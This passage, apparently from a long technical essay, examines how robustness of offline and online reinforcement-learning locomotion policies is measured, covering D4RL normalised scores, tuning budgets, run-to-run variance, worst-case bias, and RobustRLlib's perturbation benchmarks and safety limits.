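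A score of 100 also means different things across D4RL tasks. In the mazes where a ball moves to a goal, it is the performance of a hand-designed controller. In AntMaze, it is an estimate of the maximum possible performance. AntMaze rewards only reaching the goal, so a score of 66 there means a success rate of about 66%, whereas a Hopper score can't be read as a success rate.

### Crowding near the top

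*D5RL* (2024), a later set of offline tasks, describes performance on D4RL as increasingly saturated. The Walker2d medium-expert results in *Constrained Latent Action Policies* fit that description, with six of the seven between 105 and 115, although some are for the same method in different implementations. CQL already scored 111 on an earlier version of this dataset in 2020.

The pattern continues in more recent work. In 2025, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto started from a Hopper score of 111.1 before any disturbance. In the 2026 paper on density-aware safety perception (DASP), three methods scored between 104.8 and 108.6 on Hopper's medium data.

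Not all scores are close to 100. The same three methods scored only 67 to 70 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Methods are also still improving. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) extends CQL to learn from several consecutive steps at once and reports consistent gains on D4RL over methods that learn from single steps.

Policies whose nominal scores are crowded together can still perform very differently under disturbance. In the out-of-sample MuJoCo test on Hopper, for example, OSR, SDC, RORL and CQL had nominal scores within 2.1 points of each other after training on medium-expert data. That is about 68 units of return, or roughly 20 steps of good hopping. After a large knock, the best and worst were 60 points apart.

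### Averages across unlike tasks

Papers often sum or average scores over several datasets. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026), for example, sums them over nine datasets, from the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for each of the three robots. It treats a competitive total as evidence that its method works on these tasks, but not as proof that its proposed mechanism is the reason.

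A total score can hide a complete failure on one robot. Fu and colleagues reported the following scores on medium-expert data for behavioural cloning and AWR, its value-weighted variant.

| | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 35.8 | 6.4 | 111.9 | 51.4 |
| AWR | 52.7 | 53.8 | 27.1 | 44.5 |

The average scores don't show how the robots moved. Behavioural cloning has a higher average than AWR, but AWR did better on two of the three robots. With behavioural cloning, Walker2d earned a return of only 297, much less than it would have earned by standing still.

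Averages across robots are even harder to interpret under a disturbance. If Hopper starts falling almost at once and its score drops from 110 to 20 while the other two robots stay at 95, the average drops from 100 to 70. The average would be the same if each robot had lost 30 points.

Reporting results separately for each robot and dataset avoids this problem. An average can still be a useful rough summary if the individual scores appear beside it.

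### Changed physics on a fixed scale

The reference values are the returns that a random agent and an SAC expert achieved under nominal physics. Changing gravity or mass also changes the best achievable return, but the score still uses the same reference values.

Suppose a Hopper policy returns 1,800 under 40% stronger gravity, for a score of 56. If a specialist trained under that gravity returns only 2,000, for a score of 62, the policy is already close to the best known score, even though 56 seems to leave a lot of room for improvement. Under weaker gravity, the best possible return may be well above 3,234, so a policy that scores 100 could still be far from optimal.

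One solution is to calculate a second score with references measured under the altered physics:

$$\text{local score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{random, altered}}}{J_{\text{specialist, altered}} - J_{\text{random, altered}}}.$$

If the random agent still returns about −20, the policy in the example has a local score of 90. The usual score of 56 measures the robot's performance relative to the nominal expert's, while the local score measures how close the policy is to the best known performance in that environment.

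The fixed scale is practical because it needs no specialists and keeps the same unit at every point on a curve of scores against gravity. Chen and colleagues keep D4RL's references for this kind of test, while RRLS scales its scores against two trained algorithms. At any single setting, all these scales rank the policies in the same order. The choice of scale matters when a researcher averages over settings, because the fixed scale gives more weight to settings where high returns are possible.

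### Old references in new environments

Version numbers often cause confusion because D4RL numbers its datasets separately from Gymnasium's environments. "Walker2d-medium-v2" is the second revision of a dataset, whereas "Walker2d-v5" is the fifth revision of an environment.

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation describes two changes in version 5 that affect scores. One increased the right foot's friction, so the foot now slides less and needs more force to move. D4RL's expert return of 4,592.3 predates this change, so it was obtained with the lower-friction foot.

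The effect on a score depends on where the training data came from. If a policy learned from D4RL's recordings, its score in version 5 reflects both its ordinary performance and any change in behaviour caused by the dynamics shift. A policy trained on Minari's newer recordings faces no such shift in version 5, but a score based on D4RL's references still compares it with an expert on a different robot.

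The other change in version 5 is that Walker2d no longer receives the bonus for staying upright after it has fallen. Earlier versions gave the bonus at every step. Under the usual rules this hardly matters, because a fall ends the episode, but testers sometimes switch off early termination to see whether a robot can get up again. If Walker2d then falls at step 200 and lies still for the remaining 800 steps, an older version adds up to 800 to its return, or 17 points on the normalised score.

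The simplest way to measure a version effect is to run the same finished policy for 100 episodes in each version, with the same termination rules. If the results differ, the tester can train a new expert and run a new random agent in the version used for the test. If the tester also publishes the raw returns, other researchers can recalculate the scores with different references.

### Do nominal rankings survive a disturbance?

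Several experiments in earlier sections measured policies with and without a disturbance. In each of the following comparisons, the policy that performed better without the disturbance was no longer ahead with it.

| Experiment by | Robot and disturbance | Higher undisturbed score | Higher disturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayabe and colleagues | HalfCheetah, adversarial motor fault | Expert data, 89 to 47 | Medium data, 29 to 7 |
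| Qiao and colleagues | HalfCheetah, easy change of body shape | OTDF, 80 to 67 | DROCO, 39 to 30 |
| Jiang, Jiang and Tan | Walker2d, large knock | RORL, 102.4 to 102.0 | OSR-10, 88.6 to 71.8 |
| Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto | Hopper, adversarial motor fault | Training without faults, 111.1 to 84.3 | Training with faults, 83.5 to at most 16.7 |

(The scores in the first row are conversions of average returns over three offline methods.)

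The most striking result is for Hopper, where the policy trained with faults scores 27 points lower in the standard test but at least 67 points higher under adversarial faults. Anyone choosing by normalised score in the standard test would reject this policy.

The ranking also depends on the type of disturbance. With random motor faults, the HalfCheetah policies trained on expert data still outscored those trained on medium data, 65 to 43. The order reversed only when the researchers searched for a harmful fault.

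These examples show that rankings can reverse, but not how often they do. Each of the two out-of-sample MuJoCo experiments compared four methods on three robots, which gives 18 pairs of methods per experiment. In the test with medium-expert data, 12 of the 18 pairs had the same order before and after a large knock. In the later test with medium data, 16 did. If the nominal score didn't help predict the order after a knock, we would expect about nine. These counts are rough, because the pairs aren't independent and both experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers who were testing their own methods.

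Both pairs that changed order in the later test had close nominal scores, 0.4 and 3.1 points apart, but a larger gap doesn't guarantee that the order will hold. In the earlier test, RORL led OSR by 13 points on HalfCheetah without a knock and trailed it by 36 after a large one.

### What the score is good for

The normalised score is useful as a common measure of nominal performance. Researchers have used the same reference scores since 2020, so they can compare a new result with years of earlier ones. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, still uses the original formula with the v2 datasets.

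A low normalised score is also a good reason to stop and fix the policy before running an expensive perturbation test.

Fu and colleagues did not propose the score as a measure of robustness. They included the three locomotion robots partly for consistency with earlier work. They also warned that benchmarks based on data from trained agents, as the locomotion datasets largely are, can give a misleading impression of progress. Much of the difficulty they wanted to capture was in other tasks, such as the mazes and the human demonstrations.

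### What to report beside the score

The easiest addition is the distribution of returns. D4RL's scoring function takes the return of a single episode, according to the copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, so a tester who already runs 100 episodes can keep all 100 scores instead of one average. A histogram of the erratic Hopper's scores would have one peak at 100 and another near 10, with nothing at 80.

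A low percentile summarises the bad episodes in one number, but it can miss them when they are rare. The 10th percentile revealed the erratic policy's failures because they made up 22% of its episodes. If only 9% had been failures, the 10th percentile would be 3,234, as if the policy never fell. The average of the worst tenth of episodes is safer when falls are rare, since it would be about 593 in the same case.

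Reports should specify what the percentile covers. In *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) report the 10th percentile over policies instead of episodes, pooling the policies from the final 10% of training across ten runs. They chose this because an engineer with no simulator cannot reliably pick the best of these policies, and so needs to know how bad an unlucky choice could be.

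Their results show how much this can vary between robots. One experiment used recordings of an expert whose actions the researchers had corrupted with noise. The figures are 10th percentiles of performance in the paper's own units, not D4RL scores.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSE, their own method | 147.2 | 113.7 |
| BRAC | 134.0 | 17.1 |
| BCQ | 132.0 | 91.9 |
| BEAR | 117.4 | −7.0 |

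BRAC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, was second on Hopper but far behind MOOSE and BCQ on Walker2d.

Percentiles over policies and over episodes describe different risks. Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that always falls, and the other nine produce policies that never do. A few test episodes are enough to identify the bad policy. If each of the ten policies falls in 10% of episodes, none is a better choice than the others. The overall fall rate is 10% in both cases, so it helps to report the fall rate for each policy.

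Results should include fall rates for both undisturbed and disturbed episodes. If a policy falls in 22% of undisturbed episodes and 30% of disturbed ones, the disturbance adds only eight percentage points to the fall rate.

Finally, a curve of performance against perturbation strength shows how a policy performs between the nominal environment and the hardest test. Here are two made-up policies tested with a heavier torso.

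| Added torso mass | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C, score | 110 | 108 | 106 | 104 | 60 |
| Policy D, score | 110 | 90 | 75 | 66 | 60 |

Both policies have the same nominal score, the same score at 40% and the same retention. But C is much better for any load up to 30%, after which its performance collapses. The tester should add settings between 30% and 40% to find where the collapse happens, and plot the fall rate alongside the score to see whether C is slowing down or falling over.

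Chen and colleagues grouped their disturbances into four levels of strength. Across a wide range of tasks, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the strongest, a narrowing that a single average would not show.

However, their levels combine changes in opposite directions. For the three locomotion robots, the mildest level includes gravity at both 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value, and the strongest includes both 0.6 and 1.4. A policy might do well under weak gravity and fall under strong gravity, and the average would hide the difference. Plotting decreases to the left of the normal value and increases to the right shows the two effects separately.

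## Comparing methods on equal terms

If a policy from one method keeps 80% of its return with a heavier torso and a policy from another keeps 50%, the first method may be better at coping with new physics. But its training may have included heavy torsos, its developers may have tried many more settings, or the gap may be noise. The tester has to rule out these other explanations before ranking the methods.

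### What each method saw in training

In Zouitine and colleagues' RRLS results, the domain randomisation policies were trained on the test range and the TD3 policies were not, so the gap between them largely measures the benefit of that training. It provides little evidence about which method would perform better under physics that neither was trained on.

Training and testing on the same range is reasonable when engineers know the range in advance. If a robot will carry between 0 and 5 kilograms, they should train it on those loads, and a test on the same loads measures how well one policy handles known variation. Tests on held-out settings, which no method is trained on, measure how well a policy performs when the engineers' guess about the range was wrong.

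In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained robust agents with three values of one physical parameter and tested them on three held-out values, in nine MuJoCo tasks. Here are five of the tasks, with lengths in metres.

| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
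| Hopper, hopping | Calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
| Cheetah, running | Torso length | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Cartpole, swinging up | Pole length | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Cartpole, balancing | Pole length | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |

These tests differ in difficulty. Walker's longest test thigh is 60% longer than any in training, whereas two of the three test poles in the swing-up task lie between training values. A report should separate results inside the training range from results outside it, because a policy may interpolate well and still fail just outside that range.

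All the agents in the main experiment acted only in the nominal environment. When the robust agent updated its value function, however, it also used the next states that the same action would have produced under the three training settings $p_1, p_2, p_3$, and learned from the worst:

$$r + \gamma \min_{p \in \{p_1, p_2, p_3\}} Q(s'_p, a').$$

A "soft-robust" version used the average instead of the minimum. The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one on all nine tasks, and the soft-robust agent did so on eight.

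The robust agent had more information, so Mankowitz and colleagues ran two controls on Cartpole balancing and a pendulum task. In the first, they gave the ordinary agent three times as many training episodes, which didn't help. In the second, they used domain randomisation to train an agent on the robust agent's three settings, and it did clearly worse than the robust agent. The second control is more useful because both methods trained on the same physics settings. However, it covers only two simple tasks and provides little evidence about legged robots.

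The choice of nominal environment also favoured the robust agent. Mankowitz and colleagues used the smallest perturbation in the training set as the nominal environment, to highlight performance under increasingly large changes. In Cartpole, the ordinary agent did about as well as the robust one when they moved the nominal pole length closer to the test lengths. But on the pendulum, the robust agent kept a large lead when the nominal value was the middle one of the three.

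The distance between training and test values mattered for the robust agent too. Its pendulum results improved when one training value was moved closer to the test values. In the Cartpole task, its results got worse when the longest training pole was stretched to 3.5 metres, far beyond the test lengths. A held-out score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report lists the training and test values.

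Some methods are given extra information that is easy to overlook. Model-based offline methods learn a model of the robot and train on its predictions. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that earlier methods of this kind had the real environment's termination rule, such as Hopper's tilt limit, written into their code. Other offline methods have to learn the consequences of tilting from recorded data.

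### Tuning in the simulator

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the penalty for departing from recorded actions. Developers also choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, to keep. They usually make these choices by running the candidates in the simulator and keeping the best.

Choosing an offline method's hyperparameters by testing candidate policies in the environment uses information the method is supposed to do without. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that developers should instead rank the candidates with statistics computed from the recorded data. Their experiments confirmed that offline algorithms are sensitive to hyperparameters.

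If a developer trains 20 policies and keeps the one that does best with a heavy torso, the heavy-torso test has become part of training, and the winning score no longer measures performance under an unexpected change. Comparing that score with a baseline's is especially unfair if the baseline runs with its published defaults. One solution is to tune on one kind of perturbation, such as friction, and reserve another, such as torso mass, for the final test.

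Choosing a policy from recorded data alone is still difficult. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) compared several offline selection rules on energy management, stock trading and an industrial control task, and no rule was best on every task. Preferring the policy whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well, but picking at random was competitive when the developer could try only a few policies. In perturbation tests, preferring recorded behaviour could also select policies that do badly in unfamiliar states, which is a reason to use the same selection rule for every method.

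### How large a budget each method had

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov were mainly interested in the evaluation budget, which they define as the number $B$ of trained policies that a developer can try in the real environment. If $V_1, \dots, V_B$ are the returns of $B$ policies chosen at random from those trained, the quantity they report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(V_1, \dots, V_B)\right].$$

With a budget of one, this is the average return over all the trained policies, and it rises with the budget until it reaches the return of the best policy. The next table gives their results for Hopper, calculated from another group's published experiments. PLAS is an offline method that restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data.

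| Method | Hyperparameter settings tried | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 8 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |

When three policies are tested for each method, behavioural cloning is slightly ahead of CQL. CQL leads by 30% in the last column, which is the only one a conventional paper would report, but that column compares the best of 30 CQL policies with the best of three behavioural cloning policies. CQL is the better choice for someone who can test many policies, but behavioural cloning is at least as good for someone who can test only a few.

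These results are several years old and cover older algorithms, but the problem has persisted. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that many offline papers still reported performance after extensive online tuning, with different amounts of tuning for different methods. They distinguish four settings:

- The developer trains one policy and deploys it without any trials.
- The developer trains several policies and tries them in the environment before deploying one.
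- The developer deploys one of several policies and switches between them according to how they perform.
- The developer deploys one policy and continues training it online.

Most published results belong to the second setting, even when the papers present them as purely offline. Jackson and colleagues also treat the hyperparameter range as part of a method and keep it the same for every dataset, because using a different range for each task in effect means comparing a new method each time.

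Their test measures the budget in episodes instead of policies, because one episode gives only a noisy estimate of a policy's return. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with randomly drawn hyperparameters and recorded many episodes of each. They then simulated a developer choosing among eight of the 20. The developer ran one episode at a time, choosing which policy to try next by a rule that favours policies with high returns so far and policies with few trials. After each episode, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best. They repeated this simulation 500 times.

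None of the ten algorithms did consistently well across the nine datasets. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, ranked first at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, the three model-based methods never ranked higher than sixth and failed to beat behavioural cloning. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion, and good results on Hopper and HalfCheetah did not predict their performance on other tasks.

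On Hopper's medium data, more testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose a steady policy always returns 2,900, and each of three distractors returns 3,300 in half its episodes and 1,500 in the rest, for an average of 2,400. If the developer runs each policy once, there is an 88% chance that at least one distractor scores higher than the steady policy. If a distractor's low returns come from falls, it is also a poor choice for perturbation tests.

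Jackson and colleagues applied this procedure only to unperturbed environments. A tester can adapt it by choosing policies on unperturbed episodes, so that nothing is tuned on the perturbed test, and then plotting the chosen policy's return under perturbation against the tuning budget.

### Training runs and episodes

Two runs of the same training code with different random seeds can produce very different policies. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where a two-legged robot has to stand up, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000. (They averaged the score over the whole of training, so slow learning also lowers it.)

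For a comparison between two finished policies, the tester only needs enough episodes. A comparison between two methods also needs enough training runs, because each run is one sample of what the method produces. If the policies from different runs have true returns with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and the episodes of one policy have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$, the standard error of a method's average over $R$ runs with $E$ episodes each is

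$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{RE}}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 300$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}} = 500$, this gives:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 152 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 134 |
| 20 | 10 | 76 |

Quadrupling the number of training runs halves the error, while running a hundred times as many test episodes barely reduces it. A paper that reports 5,000 test episodes may have a sample size of five, if those episodes come from five training runs.

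### Intervals and failed runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticised the practice of ranking methods by a single average from a few runs. They recommend bootstrap confidence intervals. To compute one, an evaluator draws runs at random from those available, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval. When the score combines several tasks, the evaluator draws runs separately within each task.

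When comparing two methods, the most useful interval is the one for their difference. Suppose method A returns 2,000 ± 100 and method B returns 2,160 ± 100, both with 95% intervals. The intervals overlap, but if the runs are independent, the interval for the difference is about 160 ± 141, which excludes zero.

A bootstrap can't make up for too few training runs. If 10% of a method's training runs fail, a sample of five contains no failures 59% of the time, and resampling those five successes never produces a failure.

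Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is much less sensitive to a single outlier than the ordinary mean is. In robustness tests, though, the discarded runs may be the important ones. If 16 of 20 runs score 100 and the other four score 10, the mean is 82 and the interquartile mean is 100. The tester should therefore report the number of failed runs alongside the interquartile mean.

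The standard deviation can hide failures too. On a pendulum task, 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO runs failed with scores around zero, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't reach them. A confidence interval is even less suitable for showing this spread, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Tanaka and Mahmood instead recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the range of possible scores. (For MuJoCo tasks without known limits, they used the lowest and highest returns in their experiments.)

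That range needs many runs to be accurate, and a small range can also mean that every run failed. With only five runs, printing all five scores is simplest.

### Pairing the episodes

Some test episodes are harder than others, so a method that happens to face more pushes at landing will look worse even if it is just as good. Pairing removes this source of noise by giving every method the same physics, the same starting states, and the same pushes at the same steps. The tester then subtracts one method's return from the other's in each episode and averages the differences.

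If both methods' returns have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ across the paired episodes, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\sigma = 500$ and 100 episodes, the standard error of the average difference is 71 without pairing and 32 with pairing at a correlation of 0.8. Reaching 32 without pairing would take five times as many episodes. If the two robots' movements soon diverge, the correlation may be close to zero, and pairing then helps little but does no harm.

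Pairing the episodes doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. To compare methods, the tester should first average the episodes within each training run, then calculate the confidence interval from those averages. Treating 100 paired episodes from each of five runs as 500 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

### Why the worst-case score comes out too low

The lowest of many noisy averages, as in the RRLS grid, tends to fall below the true lowest return, and the bias grows with the number of settings. Suppose a policy's true return is 2,000 in every setting, its episode returns have a standard deviation of 500, and it is tested for 25 episodes in each setting. The standard error $s$ of each average is then 100. With independent, normally distributed errors, the expected lowest averages are as follows.

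| Settings in the grid | Expected gap below the true return | Expected worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5$s$ | 1,846 |
| 100 | 2.5$s$ | 1,749 |
| 1,000 | 3.2$s$ | 1,676 |

Each average has a 0.6% chance of being at least 250 too low, so about six in 1,000 will be. A fine grid makes the policy appear to lose 16% of its return in one setting, even though it has no weak settings.

This bias can also change a ranking. Suppose two policies both have a true mean return of 2,000 in every setting, but the standard deviation across episodes is 200 for the first and 1,000 for the second. With 25 episodes in each of 1,000 settings, their worst-case scores will be about 1,870 and 1,350. The tester should report that the second policy is less consistent from episode to episode, but its worst setting is no worse than the first policy's. Using fewer episodes for one method than for another creates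 the same kind of false gap.

The bias is small when one setting is far worse than the rest. If the true average return is 1,000 on a slippery floor and 2,000 in every other setting, the slippery floor will almost always have the lowest measured average, and that average is as likely to be too high as too low.

Rerunning the apparent worst setting with fresh episodes corrects the bias when every setting is equally good. But if the settings differ, the first pass may have picked the wrong one, in which case the new average is too high to be the true worst case. A more careful version has three steps:

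1. Run the full grid of 1,000 settings with 25 episodes each.
2. Rerun the 20 lowest settings with 400 fresh episodes each, which reduces the standard error to 25.
3. Take the lowest of those 20 and run it once more with another 400 episodes. Report this last average.

The second and third steps add 8,400 episodes to the 25,000 in the first. Every method, including the baseline, should go through the same steps.

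Picking the best of several checkpoints has the opposite bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the developer keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about 1.5$s$ too high. Re-evaluating the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this bias too.

Papers should also specify how they combine training runs when they report a worst case. Suppose one run returns 500 on a slippery floor and 1,500 with a heavy torso, and a second run does the reverse. Averaging the runs first gives 1,000 in both settings, so the worst case is 1,000. Taking each run's worst case first and then averaging gives 500. The second figure is more relevant to someone who will deploy a single policy. A comparison between methods is valid only if it uses the same definition for all of them.

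### The order in which to decide

The tester should make these choices before seeing any results from the methods being compared. Their order matters because later choices depend on earlier ones.

1. **The question.** Decide whether the comparison is between finished policies or training methods, and choose one main measure, such as the fall rate or the worst-case return.
2. **The test settings.** Choose the perturbations and their ranges, using only a plain baseline to check that they are neither too mild nor impossible. Set some aside for tuning and reserve the rest.
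3. **Access in training.** List the data, physical settings and knowledge of the simulator available to each method. Where these can't be equal, compare the methods in separate groups.
4. **Tuning.** Fix the hyperparameter ranges, the number of policies and trial episodes, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
5. **Sample size.** Use the baseline to estimate the variation between runs and between episodes, then set the number of each. Save one list of starting states and pushes for all methods.
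6. **Analysis.** Decide how to calculate the intervals, how to count failed runs and how to rerun the apparent worst setting.

Naming the main measure before testing is especially important in a large benchmark. The main comparison by Chen and colleagues has 220 configurations. If ten equally good methods were compared on that many, each would come first in about 22 by chance, enough for a table of selected results to make any of them look best. If an unexpected result suggests a better measure partway through, the tester can still report that measure, but should label it as a later addition and confirm the result with new training runs.

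## How far a result carries: other disturbances, safety limits and real robots

A careful test gives reliable results for the disturbances it includes, but engineers usually want to know whether those results extend further. They may ask whether a Hopper policy that handles a heavy torso will also handle delayed motor commands, or whether a ranking of policies would hold on a real robot. The broadest evidence on the first question comes from RobustRLlib, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026.

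### Whether one test predicts another

RobustRLlib has 273 perturbation configurations. The main 220, split evenly between online and offline methods, compare 14 robust methods with six standard ones on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the four severity levels change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% from normal. Another 44 configurations test different kinds of disturbance on Hopper, and the last nine include combinations. In these tests, each method was trained with five seeds, and each trained policy ran 20 paired episodes per configuration.

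In the main 220, the robust methods' lead over standard ones narrowed from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, but this may only be because both groups' scores fell. If scores of 60 and 50 both halve, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5 but their ratio stays the same.

The Hopper configurations are more relevant to transfer. They include noisy and attacked sensors, noisy and opposed motor commands, weakened motors, 60-newton shoves, and delays of up to 16 milliseconds. Among online methods, DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to SAC, did best under altered physics. It also did best under delayed commands, although its training varied only physical parameters. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the sensors, did best under corrupted observations and under corrupted commands. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance.

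Memory may explain part of ATLA-SA-PPO's success with motor faults. Its policy receives a history of 100 steps, so it could detect a constant motor error and correct for it. The library's version without memory also lacks a smoothing penalty, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Robustness to one disturbance can also carry over to new tasks when robustness to another does not. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) trained a robot-arm model on disturbed versions of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks. The model scored 91.7% when the robot's own state had changed but 20.8% when the camera calibration had changed. An engineer who expects a particular fault should test for it, regardless of which faults the method was designed to handle.

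### What the pooled scores can support

Chen and colleagues compare each robust method with the algorithm it builds on and with the average of all six standard methods. The brackets give 95% intervals over training runs.

| Group of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods in that comparison | Gain over standard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 3 | 9.5 |
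| Online, altered training environment | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 1 | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative model | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 3 | 9.8 |

The generative methods, which learn to predict possible futures, have the largest lead over the standard average. But all three build on IQL and beat it by only 2.5 points, so most of their lead comes from a strong base algorithm.

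Online methods gained more over their base algorithms than offline methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may cover too few of the tested conditions, and that offline learning's conservative updates may leave less room for improvement. Unequal training could also have contributed. Two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, as in their original experiments, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. DR-SAC trained on gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, the same range as the mildest test level for the locomotion robots.

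The overall 10.3-point lead may also depend on the mix of offline and online methods, which ran on partly different tasks. Offline methods make up four of the six standard methods (67%) but eight of the 14 robust ones (57%). If online methods scored 20 points higher on average and every method counted equally, this difference alone would produce about 2 of the 10.3 points.

Severity levels don't match across tasks. The mildest change to motor strength is 10% for Hopper but a 60% cut for FetchReach, a simulated arm. The main grid changes one thing at a time, mostly in the physics, and includes no sensor noise or delay. Its results are good evidence that robust training helps on average under single physical changes, but a poor guide to choosing a method for a particular robot.

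### Delay and combined disturbances

For the combined Hopper test, Chen and colleagues adapted the disturbance ranges from OmniH2O, a control system for a real humanoid. They varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso with 119 newtons every 625 steps, added noise to the torques, and delivered each command one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. The strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, fell below half their nominal scores. Delay alone reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds.

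The one-dimensional robot from the earlier examples shows how so short a delay can do so much harm. If each command takes effect one step late, the robot moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b_0\,a_{t-1}.$$

The full policy, $a_t = -x_t/b_0$, normally reaches the target in one step. With the one-step delay, it gives $x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-1}$ and never settles. From a displacement of 1, the robot repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The gentle policy uses half the action, so it corrects errors more slowly without a delay, but it settles with the delay, going through 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125. With a two-step delay, the full policy's swings grow, while the gentle policy still settles, but slowly.

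Altered physics harmed Hopper's performance even more than delay did, but the physics part of the test combined four changes. Chen and colleagues also ran a combined test on Pusher, an arm that pushes an object. Physics again did the most harm, which is unsurprising because joint damping alone varied from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value. Moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the arm's score by about a quarter. These rankings depend on the chosen ranges, so they don't show that physics is always the main danger.

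### Task success and safety limits

A policy can complete its task under every disturbance and still damage the robot. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated Franka arm opening a drawer. An episode counted as a success if the drawer opened more than 30 centimetres. They separately measured how much the arm strained against its joint limits, adding this up over each episode, with a maximum allowed total of 20. The tests used 14 physical settings beyond the ranges seen in training, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per setting.

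DR-PPO, which uses domain randomisation, and SPiDR-PPO, which is also trained to keep the cost within a budget, both succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none. A success rate therefore doesn't show whether a policy stays within a limit that the reward leaves out. DR-PPO was trained without a cost limit, so its result isn't evidence that domain randomisation makes a policy unsafe. The share of episodes within budget doesn't show how far an episode went over, so a cost of 21 counts the same as a cost of 2,000.

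One test measured safety on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid as the share of 20-second episodes the robot survived when its commands were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. With the two policies that had the highest performance scores, the robot survived only about a quarter of these episodes.

The standard MuJoCo return leaves out similar harms. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, has no penalty for driving a joint into its stop. A tester can read joint angles, contact forces and motor power from the simulator during the same episodes and report them beside the return.

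Some benchmarks instead combine such measures into one score. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use a weighted geometric mean, so that good speed tracking can't fully make up for a dangerous result on another measure. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while an ordinary average gives 0.5. But separate figures are better for a hard limit, because even a geometric mean lets a policy trade some safety for speed.

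### A body with 416 muscles

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers on a much more complicated MuJoCo body, a human figure with 416 muscles. Its 22 tasks range from standing to climbing stairs and opening doors. The disturbances are noise in the muscle commands, noise in the observations, and random changes in muscle force. The score for each disturbance is the area under the curve of success rate against disturbance strength, scaled to a maximum of 100.

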